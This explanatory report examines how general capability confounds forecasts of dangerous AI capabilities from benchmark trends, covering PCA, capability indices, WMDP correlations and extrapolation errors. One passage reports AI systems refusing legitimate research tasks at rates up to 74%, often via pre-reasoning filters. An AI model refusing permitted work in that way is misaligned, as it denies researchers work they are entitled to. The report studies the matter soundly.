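# General capability as a confound in forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from benchmark trends

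## Dangerous capabilities, benchmarks and trend forecasts

A dangerous capability is an AI model's ability to do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human guidance. Developers and governments test for these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and track scores across successive models partly to estimate when a model will need stronger safeguards. The scores are hard to interpret because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on most others. Virology scores rise along with mathematics and programming scores, so a higher virology score could reflect a new dangerous capability or only a general improvement in the model.

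Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early and full account of testing for dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They listed nine capabilities to watch, among them cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition and AI development (the ability to build or improve other AI systems), and warned that a developer could produce a model with such capabilities unintentionally. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Recent American state laws, including California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, use much lower thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), these two laws count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than one billion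 dollars in damage.

### How testers measure a dangerous capability

A danger benchmark is a test meant to track a dangerous capability or a proxy for one. Most track proxies, because testers can't, for example, let a volunteer grow a pathogen to check whether a model's advice works.

The simplest benchmarks for dangerous capabilities test knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark asks multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, thought many of these resembled science quiz questions. They rated the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, as much more informative. Its questions are about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. They often include images and draw on practical knowledge that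 a web search should not turn up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Cybersecurity tests are more hands-on. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional-level "capture the flag" contests, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It is one of about fifteen benchmarks that the research group Epoch AI collected for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, builds larger tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

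AISI's later cyber range, Zero Energy, has no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The conditions favoured the models because AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

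A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* timed experts on over a third of its hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to calculate how long a task the model could complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, under a fixed limit on how much text the model could process per task. The figure holds only for tasks like those in the suite, and AISI notes that models struggle with some jobs that people do quickly.

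All of these tests eventually saturate, meaning they become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI points out that this can happen below a score of 100%, because some questions contain mistakes. Ho and Berg found that most published multiple-choice biology tests had saturated by mid-2025. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could put only a very loose upper bound on the model's time horizon. New tests may not last either. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, treats this as a structural problem in which benchmarks degrade faster than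 researchers can replace them.

### How a trend forecast works

Trend extrapolation extends a pattern in past results forward in time without modeling what produces the pattern. To forecast from benchmark scores this way, an analyst collects the scores and release dates of many models. Because the concern is usually the most capable model available, the analyst keeps only the models that held the top score at release. The analyst then plots their scores against release date, fits a curve, and extends it to find the date at which it crosses a chosen threshold.

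The choice of curve depends on the kind of score. A percentage cannot pass 100, so an S-curve suits it, slow at first, steep in the middle and flat near the top. A time horizon has no ceiling and tends to grow by a constant factor over equal periods, so analysts fit an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Epoch AI, 2025) instead combines many benchmarks into one capability score and extrapolates that, because any single benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty and so saturates. The paper also acknowledges that its method, like other extrapolation, does not account for the causes of a trend and so gives no warning when those causes weaken.

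AISI's figures show how much the forecast date for a dangerous capability depends on the fitted growth rate. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months; by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If the threshold is an eight-hour working day, reaching it from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would take just under five doublings, or about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. AISI does not make this calculation, and it presents its curve as a description of past results, not a prediction. Two models that it tested soon afterwards were well ahead of both trends.

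Forecasters must also decide on a threshold. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, counts twelve developers with published safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies commonly include capability thresholds, levels at which some ability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. Developers write these thresholds in words. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

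That definition contains no score, so a forecaster has to choose one to stand in for it. Two forecasters who agree on the curve can still disagree on the date because they chose different scores. Anterola and colleagues propose a measurable threshold for cyber risk, which a model crosses if it completes "The Last Ones" even once within 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. This threshold is easy to audit, but crossing it doesn't show that a model could break into a defended company.

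Forecast dates matter because crossing a capability threshold triggers expensive, time-consuming work. When OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in cybersecurity in April 2026, one level below Critical, it introduced deployment safeguards and launched an access programme for trusted users. Developers therefore try to predict when models will cross a threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in that field.

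The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, asks signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

Governments use these trends for planning. AISI tracks the pace of cyber progress to help them prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK agency that advises organisations on defence. After the Zero Energy result, the agency's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, estimated that the same capability would reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, during 2027. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* lists the accompanying advice, which includes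 treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and patching exposed systems within hours. If the estimated date is a year too late, such preparations will be unfinished when the capability arrives, and if it is too early, it leads to restrictions on useful models and reduces public trust in the next warning.

### General capability as a confound

General capability is what a model's scores on many benchmarks have in common, summarised as one number. Epoch AI compares its own version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability that is useful across many tasks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with another model's. There are several ways to compute such a number, and all lose information. For example, a highly specialised model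 can get a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field.

Danger scores can be expected to follow general capability because dangerous and useful tasks require overlapping skills. OpenAI observes that reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments can speed up drug discovery, and that the same abilities could help a person with little expertise to recreate a biological threat. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The list of dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues drew up does not fully separate dangerous abilities from general ones either. It leaves out generally useful abilities such as understanding text, but includes long-horizon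 planning, which a model needs both for a cyberattack and for organising a conference.

This overlap makes general capability a possible confound, meaning a third variable that moves two others together, so that their association misleads about how they are linked. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Nobody would conclude that feet help with reading. For AI models the corresponding picture is this, with arrows running from cause to effect:

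```
   training compute, data and methods
                  |
                  v
          general capability
             /          \
            v            v
      ordinary          danger
      benchmarks        benchmarks
```

No arrow joins the two kinds of benchmark in this diagram, yet their scores would rise together as long as developers kept training better models. The diagram is too simple in at least one respect, because a developer can also change a danger score without much effect on most other scores, by training a model on hacking exercises or removing virology papers from its training data. Including this effect would add an arrow straight from training to the danger benchmarks. The main difficulty in interpreting a danger score is determining how much of it comes from this direct effect and how much from general capability.

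Better general reasoning and planning may well make a model more useful to an attacker. Whether general capability is a confound or part of the risk being measured therefore depends on what an analyst wants to know.

### Three questions about a danger score

People use danger scores to answer three questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Timing: when will the best score on a danger benchmark cross a given line?
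2. Specificity: does the score measure anything specific to the danger?
3. Excess: is a given model more dangerous than its general level suggests?

Two measures that share an underlying factor can predict each other even if neither causes the other, as shoe size predicts reading ability among children of different ages. General capability can therefore help forecast when models will reach a given score on a dangerous-capability benchmark. Many of these benchmarks have results for only a few models, while general capability is estimated from many scores. If the two have risen together, an analyst can forecast general capability and convert the result into an expected score on the dangerous-capability benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests this use for benchmarks with few results. The method predicts only the date of a score, and its reliability depends on the correlation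 between the two measures, which new training methods could weaken.

The same factor undermines specificity. If WMDP scores rose for three years, models could be learning things that matter for weapons, or they could merely be getting better at science exams. The trend line would look the same in both cases, and fitting it more closely would not help distinguish them. Ho and Berg conclude from results of this kind that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous.

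General capability also makes it harder to tell whether a model is unusually strong in one dangerous field. Epoch AI combined its cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, a version of its index that covers only that field, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a large jump, but it is measured against time, so a model that had improved sharply in every field would also appear months ahead, even if it were no more specialized in hacking than its predecessors. To tell whether a model stands out in cybersecurity in particular, an analyst has to compare its cybersecurity score with the score expected from its general capability.

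The capability-adjusted residual is a model's actual score on a danger benchmark minus the score its general capability predicts. To get the prediction, the analyst plots other models' danger scores against their general capability, fits a curve, and reads off the value at the model's general capability level. If models at that level typically score 60% on a virology test and this one scores 70%, its residual is plus 10 percentage points. Those 10 points might come from extra training in biology, luck on a short test, or an error in the estimate of general capability.

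A residual describes a model's profile, and a model with a higher residual can pose less total risk. A weak model with a residual of +10 may still be of no use to an attacker, while a far stronger model with a residual of zero or below may be able to take over a network.

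## Correlation studies: how much general capability explains

To compute a capability-adjusted residual, an analyst first needs a number for each model's general capability. Researchers have two main ways to get this number, both starting from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They can then check how strongly scores on a danger benchmark correlate with that number.

### Two ways of computing general capability

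The older method, principal component analysis (PCA), summarises many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied it to twelve ordinary benchmarks, including exam questions, school mathematics and tests of common sense. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting the average score across models and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model, whichever benchmark it comes from.
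2. Find the weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. This weighted sum is the first principal component, or PC-1.
3. Calculate the sum for every model. The result is the model's capability score.

When most benchmarks rise and fall together, the weights are positive and similar, and PC-1 is close to a plain average of the standardised scores. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues report, capability scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

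Even a table of random numbers has a first principal component, so it matters how much of the variation PC-1 captures. With 26 models and twelve unrelated benchmarks, PC-1 would capture roughly 20% by chance. Ren and colleagues found that it captured 70.8% for 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and 78.3% for 27 base models, which lack that training.

This share depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, PC-1 captures (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variation. The twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average among chat models, so the formula gives 70%. Finding that one component explains 71% of the variation is therefore nearly the same as finding that ordinary benchmarks correlate at about 0.7.

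PCA needs a score in every cell of the table. Real tables have many gaps, because testers drop old benchmarks once they saturate and rarely run new ones on old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem by fitting an equation to whatever scores exist:

```
score = σ(α(C − D)),   where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point, and it is steeper when the questions are similar in difficulty.

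*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, puts GPT-4 at 1.60 on its capability scale, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.97 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, the equation gives them scores of 17%, 47% and 93%. A model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet could score at most 7 points higher than GPT-5, because the benchmark is nearly saturated.

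C, D and α are unknown, so the fitting procedure starts from default values and adjusts them all together to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark still end up on one scale if a chain of benchmarks shared with other models connects them. The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does halving every C and D while doubling every α, so Epoch AI has to fix the values of two models to give its public index a scale.

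According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model.

The equation assumes there is only one kind of ability, which is a deliberate simplification, but it still fits fairly well. Its predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These percentages are inflated because the equation was fitted to the same scores.

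### The first large test of danger scores

Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety track anything besides general capability. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. For each safety benchmark, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the models' scores on it and their capability scores. The correlation is 1 when the two scores rank the models in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They repeated this with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in place of capability scores for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate.

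Their results for chat models include the following. They write correlations as percentages, so 87.5% means 0.875.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| WMDP chemistry | Hazardous knowledge | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Hazardous knowledge | −86.0% | −85.7% |
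| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% | −9.2% |

The WMDP rows have minus signs because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. They treated hazardous knowledge as unsafe, so each correct answer lowered the model's score. Plain accuracy on WMDP biology has a positive correlation of 0.875 with general capability.

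For scale, they used the 67.5% average correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks and the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. The correlations for all three WMDP subjects are well above 67.5%, and those for biology and cybersecurity are also above 81.5%.

The first comparison makes WMDP look more unusual than it is. The 67.5% is a correlation between two single benchmarks, while the WMDP figures compare one benchmark with a weighted sum of twelve, which averages out much of the noise in individual tests. A benchmark that correlated at 0.675 with each of the twelve would correlate at about 0.81 with an equally weighted sum of them. WMDP chemistry is almost exactly at that level, and the other two are slightly higher. So in 2024, a WMDP score was about as good a measure of general capability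 as a typical benchmark built for that purpose.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For the models' rank order, that share is 77% in biology, 66% in chemistry and 74% in cybersecurity. Any difference specific to weapons or hacking would have to be in the remaining quarter to a third, which also contains measurement noise. How much of it is noise depends on how reliable the tests are.

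Ren and colleagues took the correlation between WMDP and general capability as a sign that more capable models are more likely to hold knowledge that someone could misuse, and did not conclude that the benchmark is misleading. They were worried about benchmarks like TruthfulQA, where a developer can raise a "safety" score just by training a bigger model. WMDP's scoring is reversed, so a bigger model usually gets a worse result and developers can't pass off scale as safety. WMDP is also meant for testing methods that suppress hazardous knowledge, which it can do by comparing one model before and after treatment.

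This is a good defence of WMDP against the charge of safetywashing, but it doesn't establish that a rising score shows anything specific to weapons. By the paper's own standard, a rising score probably doesn't. The paper describes GPQA, which has a 77.7% correlation with general capability, as offering little beyond a measure of general capability. WMDP's correlation is stronger, and reversing its sign doesn't change how much WMDP overlaps with general capability.

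### How strong the common factor is in later studies

The models in that study are now old, but the pattern has lasted. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields, so sharing a field matters only a little. The figures for individual pairs are rough, since some pairs have only five models in common. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

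Epoch AI also correlated each of these benchmarks with the ECI and found a median correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are partly circular because all of the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, gives similar results. It treats each score as the sum of something the benchmarks share and something particular to that benchmark, and it estimates only the shared part. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied it to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. They kept only factors larger than random data would produce. Only one factor met this test, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. An earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac had put the share of variance at about 66%.

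The factor may not be stable, however. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models into four periods and ran a separate PCA on the same four benchmarks for each. PC-1 captured 79% of the variance for models up to February 2023, 92% for the following year, 80% for April to September 2024 and 64% after that. The last period began when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to companies at first all scaling up the same recipe, which improved every skill together, and later specialising.

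The four periods contain only three, eight, seven and four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so PC-1's share of the variance could not have fallen below a third in the last period, and one unusual model could change that share considerably. Krakauer calls the evidence for a second factor suggestive, which seems right. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data.

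### Why pooling old and new models inflates correlations

Krakauer also ran the analysis on all the models together, adding them in order of release. PC-1's share stayed above 90% throughout, although it was 64% for the newest models alone on the same benchmarks.

The difference arises because models released years apart differ in nearly every respect. GPT-2 XL (2019) would score below Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) on practically any test, so almost any two benchmarks will appear correlated in a sample that contains both. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability are strongly correlated across a whole school, but much less so within one class.

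Progress over time can make two weakly correlated benchmarks look strongly correlated. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at only 0.3 among models released in the same month. Suppose also that several years of progress raise both scores in step, adding three times as much variance to each benchmark as there is among those models. The correlation across all the models is then (0.3 + 3)/(1 + 3), or about 0.83.

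Epoch AI warns that the correlations in its own matrix depend partly on the time period each benchmark covers. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, which raises their correlation with other long-running benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and two benchmarks can easily rank some models differently over such a short period.

One remedy is to remove the trend over time before correlating scores. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept each model's distance from the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores. Most of the common factor remained without the trend. On a set of five benchmarks and 19 models, PC-1's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71.

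Models of the same age can still differ enormously in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in analyses like these is often little more than a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. This is consistent with the results of Ren and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 96.5% between general capability and training compute among their base models.

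In Kearns's alternative, model size influences several separate capabilities. Benchmark scores reflect those capabilities plus some measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, this version described the data better than ordinary factor analysis and no longer had a single dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method that extracts capabilities with PCA.

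Whether to remove the effects of date and size depends on the question. Better training and larger models account for much of the rise in general capability, so removing these effects takes out real improvement as well as confounding. The pooled correlation is more relevant to forecasting when the best score will cross a threshold, because that forecast concerns change over years. To judge whether one of this year's models is unusually strong in virology, an analyst should compare it with models of similar age and size. General capability probably explains less of the variation among those models, so the pooled correlation would overstate how much it explains.

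### Newer danger benchmarks

The evidence on current benchmarks of dangerous capabilities is less direct than Ren and colleagues' figures for WMDP. SecureBio has launched a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the ECI's method, and Epoch AI has its Cyber ECI, but neither announcement gives the index's correlation with general capability. The correlation for cybersecurity would be especially useful because the general ECI includes almost no hacking benchmarks. The two indices would therefore share few scores, and a high correlation would be harder to dismiss as circular.

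The nearest available figure for the ECI concerns METR's time horizons, which measure autonomous work on long tasks, much of it in software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line to predict the logarithm of the time horizon from general capability, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. General capability accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA scores alone accounted for 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A combined index thus predicts this measure better than most single tests, although the sample spans several years and so has the pooling problem.

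*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the ECI's single capability with four and lets each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. The four axes, labelled based on the benchmarks that define them most purely, are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model carries out by itself) and legacy question answering. The danger benchmarks WMDP biology and chemistry were grouped on the scientific axis with GPQA's science questions and the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

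The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index, so a single index clearly leaves out some differences between these models. For WMDP, the omitted part seems to be mostly ordinary scientific knowledge. A model could score higher on WMDP than its general capability predicts because it is good at science, with no particular strength in anything hazardous. To isolate the hazardous part of that residual, an analyst would also need to subtract ability in harmless biology and chemistry.

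One weakness of the four-axis model is that only 6% of its table of scores is filled. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The analysts had to assume, for example, that experts do at least as well as generalists on every skill and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones.

Ai2, an AI research institute, reached a similar conclusion about WMDP with a different method, BenchMIRT. It found that WMDP scores were more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. The association with general reasoning was again negative, because in this version of the scoring, models score higher when they don't provide the dangerous knowledge.

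All these results describe whole benchmarks, which can hide differences between easy and hard questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, analysed biology tests with item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may bear more closely on real risks. The 2024 WMDP correlations were calculated when the easy questions still distinguished between models, so they are weak evidence about those harder tasks.

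### Refusals and safety training

A danger score also depends on whether a model refuses to answer. Under the scoring Ai2 describes, a model that refuses a question about pathogens gets the same credit as one that can't answer it.

Refusals can have a very large effect on benchmark scores. SecureBio tested a new model on two biology benchmarks before its release and compared the results with those of earlier models. Two of the earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, but they had the highest scores after SecureBio corrected for refusals.

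If a model can answer 80% of the questions but refuses half of them at random, and the testers mark refusals as wrong, it scores 40%. When the strongest models refuse most, danger scores flatten or even fall as general capability rises, and the correlation shrinks even though the models could answer just as many questions as before. If strictness varies between companies, it adds scatter that can look like differences in skill. Excluding the refused questions helps only partly, because models are likely to refuse the most hazardous ones, which leaves a test closer to ordinary biology.

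Refusals can also come from outside the model. Wintermute et al. (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. The most common trigger was a filter that the provider applies before the model starts reasoning. The same model could therefore get different danger scores depending on how testers access it.

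Ren and colleagues could partly check for this problem because they also tested base models, which have had no training to refuse. The results were broadly similar, so safety training is unlikely to explain the 2024 WMDP correlations. Correlations calculated from public test results are harder to trust now that models and filters are stricter, unless the testers had access to versions without safeguards.

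### Deep and contingent explanations

None of these studies shows why the common factor exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities, which it calls deep and contingent. In the deep case, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that one ability, so every score rises with it. In the contingent case, a model's abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve every ability.

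The contingent and deep pictures both have precedents. DeepMind's AlphaGo fits the contingent picture, since it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text, but they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once, which fits the deep picture.

If the deep explanation is right, any training that makes a model more useful also makes it more dangerous, and general capability should keep predicting danger scores reliably. If the contingent explanation is right, the correlation lasts only as long as developers improve all skills at a similar pace. A model trained heavily on hacking alone could then score well above what the ECI predicts.

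Epoch AI ran a PCA on the scores behind its index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results. It filled in each missing score with an average from similar models, which probably strengthens any pattern already in the data. The first principal component (PC-1) explained about half the variance, a lower share than in the studies described above, and its weights were all positive and fairly even.

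The second component, which was more unexpected, had positive weights on benchmarks where a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and autonomous work, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. This suggests limits to how far improvement in one area spreads to others, as one would expect if the contingent explanation is correct.

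Epoch AI calls this evidence weak. The second component was barely larger than expected from random data, and a company's models can share a profile for reasons other than deliberate focus. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general improvement were enough on its own. This is also inconclusive, because such material might improve a model's other skills too.

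Cybersecurity provides some evidence for the deep explanation, because Claude Mythos Preview's skill there reportedly came from more general training. But that training included coding, which is closely related to hacking, so this shows only that skills carry over between neighbouring fields.

Epoch AI proposes a better test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and see whether it follows the common factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by adapting three psychological tests for language models. Across ten models, the average result correlated at 0.86 with general capability, but one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the low correlation could be chance, and poor visual perception could explain it as well as a separate reasoning skill could. It is also hard to know which benchmarks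 are unusual for a model when its developer does not publish the training data.

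## Theory: how a shared general factor distorts an extrapolated date

If developers can change one skill separately from the rest, a model's level in a dangerous field is the sum of a general part and a specific part:

```
L = G + S
```

L is the model's level in a field such as hacking, G is its general capability, and S is the part of L specific to the field. Specialised training can raise S, and filtering the training data can lower it. All three are in the same units, such as points on the ECI. S is zero when a model is as good at hacking as expected from its general capability. Real abilities may not simply add up, since a stronger model may gain more from the same specialised training, but the dating errors appear even in this simple case.

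### One past and three dates

In an invented example, the best models have a G of 156, which rises by 12 points a year. S is 0 and always has been. Experts consider a model dangerous once L reaches 180, so 24 points remain and the trend gives a crossing in 2 years. That date depends on what developers do next:

| What happens next | Growth of L per year | Points left | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
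| Nothing changes | 12 | 24 | 2 years |
| Specialised training adds 6 points a year to S | 18 | 24 | 1.33 years |
| Data filtering cuts S by 12, once | 12 | 36 | 3 years |

In all three cases L was 132 two years ago and 144 a year ago, and is 156 today. These points lie exactly on a line, so a standard confidence interval around the 2-year forecast would have zero width. Yet the possible dates are 20 months apart. The third date also assumes that every leading developer filters its data. If one doesn't, its models still cross in 2 years.

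The trend doesn't show how much of the past rise in L came from G and how much from S either. A rise of 12 points a year could be 12 from G and none from S, or 8 and 4, or 0 and 12. Estimating G from other benchmarks can help separate the two, but even if we knew exactly how S had changed in the past, we wouldn't know a developer's plans for the next model.

A one-time change in S moves the date by the size of the change divided by yearly growth. Here that is 12/12, or one year, however far away the threshold is. A change in the growth rate matters more for distant thresholds. With 24 points to go, an extra 6 points a year brings the crossing forward by 8 months. With 72 points to go, the same increase brings it forward by 2 years.

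Extrapolation can also give a date that is too early. Suppose G is 156 and still rising by 12 points a year, but developers spent the past year training models heavily on hacking exercises, which raised S from 0 to 6. L therefore rose from 144 to 162. An analyst who extends that growth of 18 points a year expects the crossing in 1 year. If further training on the exercises leaves S at 6, L goes back to rising by 12 points a year, and the crossing takes 1.5 years.

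The essay *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument about real models. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and more recently about tenfold a year. The essay forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Time horizons would reach a threshold ten times the current level in one year at the faster rate and in about 2.1 years at the slower rate.

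The growth rate of G can also change, which shifts the forecasts for every dangerous field together. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the invented example, doubling the growth of G brings the crossing forward to 1 year away, and METR's range would put it between 8 and about 18 months away. The estimate rests largely on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

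A clear jump in the data can be read as either a one-time step or a change in the growth rate. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Results from unreleased models ruled out that reading, but outside forecasters don't normally have those results. In the invented example, a single 6-point jump in G would bring the crossing forward by 6 months, while a doubling of G's growth would bring it forward by a year.

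Forecasters can look for such changes statistically, but this produces false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this on simulated scores. With moderate noise, its method detected a doubling in the growth of general capability within two or three months. It also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that contained none. A change in S would usually be harder to detect, because a single field has fewer benchmarks.

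### False corroboration

When five biology benchmarks all rise, much of the rise in each comes from G, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence that models are becoming more useful for making weapons. An analyst who misreads one score will probably misread the others in the same way.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much such sources are worth together. If n sources estimate the same quantity and their errors correlate at r, they carry as much information as this number of independent sources:

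```
n / (1 + (n − 1)r)
```

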